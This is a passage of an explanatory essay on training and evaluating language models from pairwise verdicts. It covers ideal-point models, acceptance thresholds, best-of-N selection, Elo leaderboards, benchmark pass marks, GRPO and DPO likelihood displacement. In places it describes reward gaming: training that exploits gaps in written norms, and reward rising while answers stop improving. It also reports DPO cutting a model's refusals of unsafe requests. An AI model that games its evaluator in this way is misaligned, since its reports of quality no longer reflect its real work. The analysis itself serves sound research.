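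The estimate depends on the rule for distance. If the user cares about ratios, so that twice the ideal length is as bad as half of it, the dividing points are the square roots of 100 × 180 and 100 × 300. The ideal would then lie between about 134 and 173 words. The verdicts fit both rules, and only further comparisons could show which rule is right for this user.

This model makes stronger predictions than a list of scores. A Bradley-Terry model could also rank 180 words first, 100 second and 300 third, but without further assumptions those scores wouldn't show whether the user would prefer 160 words to 240. The unfolding model predicts that the user would choose 160, because the ideal is below 200, the midpoint between the two lengths.

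It also rules out some rankings. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* gives the number of rankings that different ideal points can produce for *m* items on a line, which is *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 when all the halfway points are different. For the three lengths, that is four of the six possible rankings. Nobody could rank 180 words last, because every ideal length is closer to 180 than to at least one of the others. Majority votes therefore can't form a cycle as they do in Condorcet's example, where each of the three answers comes last for one of the raters. This holds only for a single line, and raters who weigh several criteria differently can still produce a cycle.

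The *PAL* framework (2024) applies the idea to language models whose users want different things. A neural network turns each pair of prompt and answer into a point in a space with many dimensions. Each user's ideal point is a mixture of a few prototypes that all users share. With only one dimension, length, the prototypes might be 120 and 320 words. A user whose mixture is 80 percent the shorter and 20 percent the longer would have an ideal of 160 words (0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 320).

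PAL predicts that the user will choose the answer with the smaller squared distance from the ideal. If the ideal is 160 words, the squared distance is 400 for an answer of 180 words and 3,600 for one of 100 words, so PAL predicts that the user will choose the 180-word answer. Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and each user's mixture until PAL's predictions fit the recorded choices.

The network can learn to avoid the second-best problem. If users keep rejecting confident wrong diagnoses, training can place those answers far from the ideal, however many features they share with it. But then the users' comparisons, rather than the ideal, determine which answers count as close. The ideal point also may not correspond to any answer someone could write.

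### Preferences or agreed norms

An ideal point learned from users' choices describes what they like, including flattery if they like it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should not treat preferences as the target. They say that preferences don't adequately represent human values and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align each system with norms that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those norms.

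*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the view that pairwise labels are evidence about norms. A rater who picks one of two answers to a stranger's question about warfarin is usually judging which is better as an answer from a medical assistant, rather than reporting a personal wish. Sanford makes the same point by asking "A good what?" A customer service chatbot and a research assistant can require opposite rankings of the same answers, so a label loses part of its meaning if it doesn't record what the rater was asked to judge.

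Defenders of preferences can reply that people often recognise quality that they can't put into words. The results from lawyers in *JudgmentBench* give this some support, but it is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because much of the difference was associated with length. Written norms also have gaps that training can exploit, as Mahmoud and colleagues found. And people who disagree about norms may negotiate for years without settling anything, but each of them can compare two answers without waiting for an agreement.

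The last reply is weaker than it seems, because somebody still has to combine the comparisons. Counting votes can produce cycles, and it ignores how much is at stake for each person. Whoever writes the raters' instructions also sets a norm, usually without negotiating it with anyone. Written norms are easier to inspect and change than comparisons. A developer who decides that answers should be shorter can edit a sentence in a written norm, but may have to collect thousands of new labels to retrain a reward model.

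In practice developers combine comparisons with written standards, since raters follow written guidelines and methods such as *OpenRubrics* derive rules from raters' choices. The choice between them matters most when they conflict. In the earlier example about ibuprofen for a headache, 62 percent of comparisons favoured the short answer over the one with a warning about blood thinners. A developer who follows the votes will leave the warning out, but a norm that medical answers must mention common dangerous interactions would require it. People could agree on that norm without agreeing on the best possible answer.

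## Deciding whether an output or a system is good enough

A norm that medical answers must mention dangerous interactions separates the answers a clinic could send from those it couldn't, but a ranking doesn't. If a judge ranks four answers from A (best) to D (worst), the ranking is the same whether none of them are acceptable, only the top one, two or three are, or all four are. All four answers about warfarin are acceptable, and none of the answers about sildenafil are. Scores fitted to pairwise verdicts can't show which answers are acceptable either, because adding a constant to every score leaves every comparison unchanged.

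The most direct remedy is to show a doctor one answer at a time and ask whether the clinic could send it. Developers who already collect comparisons can instead give raters one more option.

### Letting raters choose "neither"

Rho and Lee train a reward model on choices in which raters may reject every response they see. Rejection, the outside option, has a score of its own. As in Thurstone's account, raters pick whichever option makes the best impression at that moment. With the kind of noise that Rho and Lee assume, a rater who sees responses A and B chooses with these probabilities:

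P(A) = e^*R*A / (1 + e^*R*A + e^*R*B)

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + e^*R*A + e^*R*B)

*R* is a response's score minus the score of rejection, so rejection has an *R* of zero, and the 1 in each formula is e^0. Without that 1, the first formula would be the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose raters see two answers, A and B, from each batch of medical answers and can choose A, B or neither. Suppose also that each answer's score equals its true quality.

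| | Choose A | Choose B | Choose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch one (qualities 4 and 3) | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Batch two (qualities −1 and −2) | 24% | 9% | 67% |

In both batches, 73 percent of the raters who pick an answer pick A, so only the last column separates the batches.

Dividing the first formula by the second leaves e^(R_A). A response's score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of how often raters choose it to how often they choose neither. Answer A scores 4 in batch one and −1 in batch two. The data now determine the constant that pairwise verdicts leave open. If a developer added 5 to both scores in batch two, the model would predict that 1 percent of raters choose neither, but 67 percent actually did.

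The method needs some raters to reject both answers. In batch one, there is about a one-in-four chance that none of 100 raters would choose "neither", and the developer would then know only that the line is somewhere well below A. Rho and Lee accept that the "neither" option adds little when nearly all of a system's answers are good.

Developers also have to preserve the proportions in the data. Discarding examples of the most common kind, a common way to balance a dataset, would move the zero. If a developer threw away three-quarters of the "neither" verdicts, every score would rise by the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. Answer A in batch two would go from −1 to 0.4, and the model would approve it.

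At least one dataset already contains this kind of verdict. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference could label a pair "Neither response is valid", but Rho and Lee report that its developers used the label only to clean the data, by excluding those pairs. Excluding them stops a model from learning that the better of two invalid answers is a good one, but it also discards evidence about the threshold for a valid answer. If raters had labelled the sildenafil answers correctly, this filter would have removed every pair of them.

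### What the zero means

Raters would accept a response with a score of zero half the time if they saw it alone. Rho and Lee assume that this threshold depends on the prompt, because people tolerate small errors in a creative piece but not in a factual answer. The model learns only how far each response lies above or below the threshold, so nobody specifies the threshold or estimates it separately.

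Zero is therefore a threshold, not an ideal. A response that scores 4 is well above that threshold, but another could score 9. Raters can reject all the sildenafil answers without imagining the best possible reply.

A clinic may want a stricter threshold than the raters' threshold of zero. If sending an unacceptable answer does 19 times as much harm as withholding an acceptable one, the clinic should send an answer only if it is more than 95 percent likely to be acceptable, which corresponds to a score of about 2.9. In batch one, A and B would pass, but C and D would not.

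That calculation measures acceptability by the raters' approval, which is a mistake if they don't know the subject. Raters who don't know that nitroglycerin and sildenafil are dangerous together would rarely choose "neither", so all four dangerous answers might score above zero.

The formula also gives odd results when raters see many similar answers. It implies that they would reject a single answer with a score of −1 about 73 percent of the time, but would reject all ten of ten such answers only 21 percent of the time, because each answer has an independent chance of being overrated. This is hard to believe if all ten make the same dangerous claim, since a pharmacist who rejects one will reject the rest. Rho and Lee consider the independence assumption tolerable for answers to a single prompt, but say that closely related options would need a more complex model of the noise.

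### Why the line must rise with the number of attempts

Knowing where zero is doesn't make best-of-N sampling safe. If reward models never made mistakes, order alone would be enough to choose well: *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. Real ones are far from this. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) had 14 evaluators, nearly all of them reward models, pick one of 32 answers to each question on five benchmarks. In 30 of the 70 tests, the evaluator did worse than a rule such as "always return the seventh answer". (The comparison used whichever number turned out best in hindsight, which favours the rule a little.)

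Rho and Lee measured how such mistakes affect a reward model that has a zero. They used a language model with 270 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to complete film reviews from their opening words. A program that detects sentiment scored each completion from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and anything above zero counted as acceptable. To simulate raters, they added random noise to these scores and recorded whether the first completion, the second or "neither" then scored highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

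They then counted false acceptances, cases where the reward model scored the chosen completion above zero but the completion was actually unacceptable. These rose from 104 when the system generated one completion per prompt to 210 when it generated 32, even though the average true score of the chosen completions improved.

The zero didn't prevent this because, when the highest of many noisy scores is chosen, a bad answer that the model overrates is more likely to come first than one it scores correctly. If every answer to a hard prompt is bad but the reward model mistakenly scores 5 percent of them above zero, the top score will be above zero whenever the sample includes one of those answers.

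| Answers generated | Chance that at least one scores above zero | Share of answers that can pass if this chance is to stay at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 56% | 0.32% |
| 32 | 81% | 0.16% |

False acceptances grew much less than this in the experiment, presumably because many prompts were easier. On an easy prompt, generating more answers also makes it more likely that a really good one will win.

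Generating more answers doesn't always solve the problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses an evaluator that only approves or rejects. Suppose 10 percent of a system's answers are right, and the evaluator approves all the right ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it approves 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so an approved answer is right 69 percent of the time, however many the system generates. If only 1 percent of the answers are right, that falls to 17 percent. Rejecting right answers by mistake does less harm, because an evaluator that misses half the right answers but never approves a wrong one will still find a right one eventually.

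#### Rho and Lee's rule

Rho and Lee's solution is to raise the threshold as N grows. They collect the reward model's scores for answers to hard prompts and write *F*(*r*) for the share of scores at or below *r*. The threshold for N answers, *τ*, is the score at which

*F*(*τ*)^N = *F*(0)

The left-hand side is the chance that all N answers score at or below the threshold *τ*, and the right-hand side is the chance that a single answer scores at or below zero. Making them equal keeps the chance of a false acceptance on a hard prompt about the same as with one answer, as in the last column of the table. In the film-review experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for 4 answers, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

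The system generated 16 completions and stopped if the best one passed the threshold for 16. Otherwise it generated 16 more and compared the best of all 32 with the threshold for 32.

| | Best of 32, threshold at zero | Up to 32 in two rounds, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable completions accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable completions rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Share of acceptable completions accepted | 95.4% | 65.7% |
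| Average true score | 0.486 | 0.466 |

Rho and Lee emphasise the 70 percent fall in false acceptances and the small fall in the average score, but the stricter system also rejected about a third of the acceptable completions. The average score hardly reflects this, probably because it includes the best completion found even when the system would have withheld it. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. Withholding a good answer does little harm if a clinic can pass the patient's question to a pharmacist, but it may do a lot of harm if the patient has nobody else to ask.

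With the threshold left at zero, the same two rounds instead reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, because the system could stop as soon as it found anything acceptable. It made 225 false acceptances.

The evidence for the rule is thin. The experiment used only simulated raters, with exactly the kind of noise that the reward model assumes. Rho and Lee also describe 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000, so the differences between methods are more informative than the totals.

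The rule has two weaknesses that a larger experiment wouldn't remove. First, it depends on rare, extreme scores. In the illustration with 32 answers, only about one score in 600 lies above the threshold, so a developer with 3,000 scores would estimate the threshold from about five of them. Second, the rule relies on the reward model to identify the hard prompts. Rho and Lee generated 150 completions for each of 500 prompts, and a prompt counted as hard only if the model scored at most one of the 150 above zero. If the model consistently overrates the bad answers to a prompt, that prompt won't count as hard, and its scores won't help raise the threshold.

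### Leaderboard ratings and what they are relative to

Even the best available system may not be good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a test of six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

A win rate depends on the opponent. The same system may beat a weak rival 80 percent of the time and a strong one only 20 percent. Many leaderboards therefore combine the comparisons into Elo ratings, which come from chess and are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a 400-point lead about 91 percent.

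Only the gaps between ratings affect these percentages, so someone has to choose a reference point for the scale. One convention keeps the average rating at 1000. Suppose three systems have ratings of 1100, 1000 and 900, and a new system joins, rated 300 points above the best of them. Every rating then has to fall by 100 to restore the average. The old systems drop to 1000, 900 and 800, although their outputs have not changed.

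Fixing one system's rating prevents this. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard for professional work such as preparing documents and plans, keeps the rating of one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margin of error was about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

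Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains how the same company converts ratings from another of its tests, AA-Briefcase, into scores for its overall index. The scale sets GPT-5.5's rating at 1000, and the company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2000, so a rating of 1500 contributes 0.5. The 500 and the 2000 are reference values that the company chose and may revise as models improve. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model completed half the work, even though it looks like a mark out of 1.

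An anchor makes ratings comparable over time, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Claude Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 implies that it would beat the DeepSeek model about 82 percent of the time, but doesn't show whether either model's work is fit to use. If four systems each gave one of the dangerous answers about sildenafil, a leaderboard could still fix any of them at 1600 and rate the others correctly relative to it.

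### How exam boards carry a pass mark from year to year

Exam boards have to solve this problem every summer, because a paper may be harder than last year's, in which case the same mark represents better work. In England they have piloted comparative judgement for this. Judges compare pupils' scripts from both years without seeing the marks, and a statistical model places all the scripts on one scale.

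Suppose last year's pass boundary was 60 marks, and scripts with 60 marks lie at 0.4 on the joint scale. If this year's scripts at 0.4 have about 56 marks, the equivalent boundary this year is 56. The judges only compare scripts and don't have to decide whether any script deserves to pass, because the boundary comes from last year's decision.

Comparison can therefore transfer a threshold, but someone must already have set it. If each year's boundary depends only on the year before, small errors can accumulate. A judging panel that is half a mark too lenient every year lowers the standard by five marks over ten years. Keeping some scripts from the first year and comparing new ones directly with them would reveal this.

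A developer could do the same with a chatbot. The clinic would choose an answer about warfarin that it considers barely acceptable, and judges would compare new answers with it. This reference item can mark the threshold because a qualified person has assessed it, not because it is good. The clinic would need other reference items for other questions, since an answer about warfarin doesn't help judges assess one about sildenafil.

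Leaderboards can use the method too. If someone examines the work of an anchor system rated 1600 and decides that it is just good enough for a particular job, 1600 becomes the pass mark for that job.

### Approval by a maintainer and comparison with a professional

Some benchmarks have a threshold from the start. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to assess whether a software project's maintainer would merge each change an AI system makes, meaning accept it into the code. Maintainers define what this requires in their own projects (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

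According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the current version of the benchmark has 132 tasks, written by more than 20 open-source developers who spent over 40 hours on each. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted score from a rubric. Many requirements do not appear in the instructions. For example, if the request describes a bug that also exists in a similar part of the code, a good engineer would fix it in both places.

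| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These percentages are average scores in which a change that fails any blocking criterion counts as zero, so they are not merge rates. A score of 45 could mean that half the changes passed every blocking criterion and averaged 90 on the rubric, or that 60 percent passed and averaged 75. At least 45 percent must have passed, because no change can score above 100.

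How a benchmark combines its criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria. Artificial Analysis reports both the average share of criteria that a model meets and the share of attempts that meet all of them. If a model met each criterion 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet every criterion on a typical task only about half the time. The second figure is more useful to someone who needs a document with no mistakes.

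GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, instead compares a system's work with a professional's. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours each on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human expert, and ranks them. The public leaderboard gives both the share of wins and the share of wins and ties combined. A model with 45 wins, 25 ties and 30 losses would score 45 percent on the first measure and 70 percent on the second.

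The latest prominent result from human graders is about a year old. In *GDPVAL*, Arora (2025) reports a score of 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 against industry professionals. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026). More recent models have ratings on GDPval-AA, which uses OpenAI's tasks but compares the models' work with that of other models.

The professional's work is a reference item. Matching it is a sensible target when the alternative to using a model is paying that professional, but it isn't a threshold for usable work. A model can write a report that a client would accept and still lose to an excellent one, or write one that nobody should use and still beat a poor one. Two models that each lose 30 percent of their comparisons may be very different to work with if one loses because its formatting is plain and the other because it invents figures.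 FrontierCode's blocking criteria are meant for failures of the second kind.

A benchmark can turn a human reference into a pass mark by requiring systems to beat it. FrontierCS 2, from researchers at Berkeley, does this with 48 published computer science papers. The researchers delete the code for a paper's main contribution and give an AI agent five hours to write something better than the original (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. This threshold is far above what most users need, since code almost as good as the original would be useful but would fail.

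### Who sets the threshold, and how it moves

Raters set the threshold in Rho and Lee's method, maintainers set it in FrontierCode, and the person whose work is used for comparison sets it in GDPval. These people may not be the ones harmed by a mistake. A maintainer who has to look after code for ten years has good reason to be strict, but a rater who approves a medical answer will never meet the patient it might harm.

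Some changes in a threshold are deliberate. FrontierCode 2.0 has 43 percent more blocking criteria than the original version, and every model in the table scored lower than on version 1.1. The tasks also became larger, so stricter criteria explain only part of the drop in scores. A company that accepted any model scoring above 50 would have approved Claude Opus 5.5 on the older version and rejected it on the newer one. The benchmark may also be stricter than maintainers usually are. Cognition found overlooked problems in code that projects had already merged, and in 80 percent of the tasks its reference solution differs from the merged one.

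Rating scales also change. Claude Fable 5 led GDPval-AA with a rating of 1932 on 11 June 2026 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). *GDPval-AA v2*, from systems-analysis.ru, reports that four days later Artificial Analysis changed the method and moved the scale so that work by human experts would be at about 1000. For the current version, Artificial Analysis fixes the DeepSeek model at 1600. The current leader's 1866 isn't directly comparable with June's 1932, so the lower rating doesn't show that the best model has got worse. A buyer whose contract required "at least 1900" would have to work out what that threshold means on the new scale.

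Raters can change too, and this is harder to notice because no version number records it. Raters who have spent a year reading better answers may reject ones they would once have accepted. A developer can check for this by mixing old borderline answers in with the new ones. If raters used to accept the old answers half the time and now accept them 40 percent of the time, the zero on Rho and Lee's scale has risen by about 0.4. The developer could subtract that amount to restore the old threshold, but should first ask the raters why they have become stricter, because they may have learned to spot errors they used to miss.

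## Training a model on relative verdicts

A clinic deciding whether to send an answer needs a threshold. In training, however, the developer changes how often a system gives each of its possible answers. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the system can give one answer more often only by giving others less often. Training might therefore need only comparisons, and in one important case this is nearly true.

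### When a missing zero does no harm

Developers often train a system to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty keeps the system close to the kinds of answers that the reward model learned to score. Training then maximises

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / starting probability)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Zhao proves which policy, or set of probabilities, does this best. At the best policy, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the reward minus β times the logarithm must be the same number for every answer. Rearranging gives

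new probability = starting probability × e^(reward/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding a constant *c* to every score a reward model gives for a prompt multiplies each answer's term by e^(*c*/β). *Z* is the sum of those terms, so it is multiplied by the same factor, and the constant cancels when each term is divided by *Z*. Suppose a system starts by giving A, B, C and D equally often and β is 1.

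| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After training, batch one (4, 3, 2, 1) | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| After training, batch two (−1, −2, −3, −4) | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |

A reward model that wrongly scored the dangerous answers about sildenafil 4, 3, 2 and 1 would lead to the same policy as one that scored them correctly. Pairwise verdicts can't determine the constant, but this kind of training needs neither the constant nor a description of the best possible answer.

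It does need the gaps between scores. A ends up with 33 percent if β is 5 and 86 percent if β is 0.5. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who knows only the order of the answers can't predict the result.

The missing zero does no harm even when a good answer is rare. Suppose the system also has a 1 percent chance of referring the patient to a pharmacist instead of giving advice, and that this reply has a quality of 1. Training with β at 1 raises that chance to 16 percent. But if the chance starts at one in a million, it rises only to about one in 50,000. An answer with no chance of being given stays at zero, whatever its reward. Zhao notes that language models rarely rule out a reply completely but can make one astronomically unlikely.

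### Scoring answers against their own group

Developers can't list every possible answer and calculate the best policy, so they sample some answers and adjust the system a little at a time. A popular method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains in simple terms. The system answers the same prompt several times, and an evaluator scores each answer. The training signal for an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training then makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. If four attempts at a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the signals are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

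Subtracting the average, as in reward centering, gives the two batches of medical answers the same scores. Both batches have a standard deviation of about 1.12, so their training signals also match.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in batch one | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Signal in batch two | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Training therefore reinforces the least bad of the four dangerous answers as strongly as it reinforces the best of the four usable ones. It also discourages C and D in the first batch, although a clinic could send either.

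These signals come from the true qualities, so a better evaluator would not change them. If a rubric gives one group scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and another 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, both groups again get the same signals. Even if the developer paid doctors to write a rubric that separates safe answers from dangerous ones, the subtraction removes that information before it reaches the system.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Scores of 4.03, 4.02, 4.01 and 4.00 give the same four signals again, so trivial differences can have as much influence as serious ones. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) analyzes the extreme case where a system has only two possible answers. The signal depends on which answer scores higher and how often the system gives each one, but not on how far apart the scores are.

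Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found that failures were rewarded when they trained a language model to judge pairs of answers to coding and maths problems. For one pair, the model rated the wrong answer above the right one and received a reward of −1. The mean reward for its group of attempts at that pair was −1.125, so the wrong verdict got a signal of +0.125 before any division. In one batch from early in training, 18 percent of all attempts were failures with a positive signal.

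Their remedy is to subtract the group's average or a fixed threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of zero, the four answers about sildenafil would get −1, −2, −3 and −4. The usable answers about warfarin average 2.5, which is above the threshold, so they would still be scored relative to one another.

The threshold had small effects. A judge trained on coding problems averaged 65.5 percent on coding with the threshold, compared with 67.1 percent with ordinary GRPO. On maths, it averaged 61.7 percent with the threshold and 60.2 percent with ordinary GRPO. Judges trained on maths did slightly worse on maths with the threshold, and about equally well on coding.

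### Whether "less bad" is good enough

A defender of GRPO can reply that moving towards the less bad answer is still progress. If the system must give one of the four answers about sildenafil, advising the patient to sit down when dizzy is better than suggesting a larger dose. The cancellation result supports this reply, because subtracting a fixed number from every score for a prompt lowers every policy's average reward by the same amount and so can't change which policy is best. A threshold can make a difference only because each update relies on a few sampled answers, which may be why Garg and colleagues saw such small effects.

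The system can also keep improving as long as it sometimes produces a better output. Suppose the refusal, which has a quality of 1, replaces D in the second group. The scores are now 1, −1, −2 and −3. The refusal gets a signal of 1.52, and the signal for A drops from 1.34 to 0.17. Once refusals are common enough that two appear in a group with A and B, the signal for A is negative.

The reply fails if declining to answer was the right response and the system never sampled it. If the system refuses with a probability of 1 percent, about one in 25 groups of four responses will include a refusal. If the probability is one in a million, only about one group in 250,000 will, and by then training may have made A the system's usual answer. Every update would have looked like an improvement even though every patient received dangerous advice.

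Penalising all four answers only partly solves this, because it makes the system less likely to repeat them without indicating what it should say instead. The system might refuse, or it might find a fifth way of calling the combination safe. A threshold is more useful for alerting the developer that a group contains nothing worth reinforcing. If every answer falls below it, the developer can write an acceptable one and add it to the training data.

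### Adding costs, comparing prompts and deciding when to stop

Developers often combine a learned reward with other terms, such as a penalty for unsafe advice. The reward's unknown constant still doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. But the penalty and the reward need a common unit. Suppose a developer subtracts 2 points from any answer that omits a common drug interaction. If the reward model scores a short answer without the warning 1 point above a careful one, the careful answer wins by 1 after the penalty. But unanimous verdicts don't determine the size of the gap, and if longer training widens it to 5 points, the short answer wins by 3.

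The reward scale needs a meaningful zero if the developer assigns one option a fixed reward by hand. Suppose a refusal always earns 0 and the true scores of the four dangerous answers are all negative. Refusing should then be the best choice, but it becomes the worst if the reward model has shifted those scores to 4, 3, 2 and 1.

GRPO can also distort a penalty even after the developer has chosen the right unit. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses a reward that gives a correct answer 1 point minus a small penalty for length, and gives a wrong answer 0. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per word, and a group contains two correct answers, of 200 and 400 words, and two wrong ones. The 200-word answer is shorter than the correct answers' average of 300 words. But the wrong answers have no length penalty, so they enter the group average as if they had zero words and lower it to 150. The 200-word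 answer therefore loses 0.05 for length when it should have gained 0.1.

Dividing by the standard deviation can remove the length penalty completely. If only one of four answers is correct, its signal is 1.73 whether it scored 0.9 for being concise or 0.1 for rambling. On a hard problem, where correct answers are rare, the length penalty may have no effect.

Comparing prompts also requires a common scale. A developer may want to spend more effort on the questions a system handles worst, but can't identify them from the training signals, which average zero in every group. Scores from a reward model trained only on pairs within each prompt aren't reliable for this either.

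The same applies to deciding when to stop training. In the example with β at 1, training raises the average quality of the warfarin answers from 2.5 to about 3.5, and of the sildenafil answers from −2.5 to about −1.5. A reward model with an unknown constant would show a rise of about one point in both cases. A developer who stops when the curve flattens would therefore stop in both, although the second system still gives only dangerous advice. The developer needs a threshold to know whether the system is ready, and would need an ideal only to establish that no further improvement was possible.

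The reward may also keep rising after the answers stop improving, as it did when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with rubrics. To catch this, the developer has to check the answers without relying on the same evaluator.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a system on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best penalised policy in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

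reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + β × log *Z*

Log *Z* is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. The developer can put the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the model until the preferred answers have higher rewards.

The cancellation saves a lot of work, but it leaves the probability of each answer unconstrained. Suppose a system starts with a 10 percent chance of giving the preferred answer and the same chance of giving the rejected one.

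| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Possible result 1 | 15% | 3% | 82% |
| Possible result 2 | 5% | 1% | 94% |

In both results the preferred answer is five times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is the same. But in result 2 the system gives the preferred answer half as often as before, and 14 percent of its replies have moved to answers that no rater compared.

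In real training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers can fall. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, on 100 pairs for a thousand rounds. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the preferred answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. Training succeeded as measured by the loss, because the gap between them grew from 12 to 129. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both probabilities also fall on data the model has not trained on.

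#### Where the lost probability goes

Several teams had already noticed this fall in the preferred answer's probability when Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and showed how harmful it could be. They trained small models to prefer one single-word answer to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

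The proposed explanation is that training moves a model along the difference between the two answers. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so the difference between them contains little of it. What remains may point towards unrelated words or even the opposite answer. With "No" and "Yes", disagreement would have been most of the difference.

Researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. The models already refused many of these requests, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs both answers were refusals, and DPO taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. The share of requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The training made the model less safe even though every comparison could have been labeled correctly.

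Displacement is often harmless, because the probability may move to answers that mean the same as the preferred one. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many systems. Displacement is riskier when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

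#### Explanations and remedies since 2024

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty for leaving the starting model. Developers intend the penalty to cover every possible answer, but the DPO loss also fits a problem in which it covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that problem cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset, preferred or rejected, to at most 37 percent of its starting value. The figure is 1/e, the point at which the usual penalty on a single answer is lowest. Pipano and colleagues propose a penalty that is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. In their experiments, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

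Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, blame the cancelled *Z*. The loss doesn't keep the total probability of the two answers steady, so they add a penalty for changing it, adjusted for answer length. In the example above, this would favour result 1, where the total falls from 20 to 18 percent, over result 2, where it falls to 6 percent. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20 percent on AlpacaEval and more than 9 percent on general benchmarks. They also found that a few words in each answer account for much of the fall, which may explain why systems can write better after DPO even though the preferred answers become less likely.

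Other remedies act directly on the preferred answer to keep its reward from falling. *ACPO* (2026) does this for models that work with images and text. Under DPO, the preferred answer's reward rose and then sank to about 2, while ACPO kept it near 10, with a slightly wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers. A common alternative is to add a term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used such a term, the preferred answer's reward stayed within 0.08 of zero while the rejected answer's fell to −14.2. The experiment had no run without the term, so it doesn't show how much the term helped. Razin and colleagues found that a similar term stopped refusals from falling, but training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusals more.

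Most of these remedies add a level that the preferred answer, or the pair as a whole, should keep to, which a comparison between the two answers doesn't supply. They take that level from the starting model, which serves as a reference item and doesn't have to be good. None of the remedies requires an ideal.

### Learning from pairs and training on single scores

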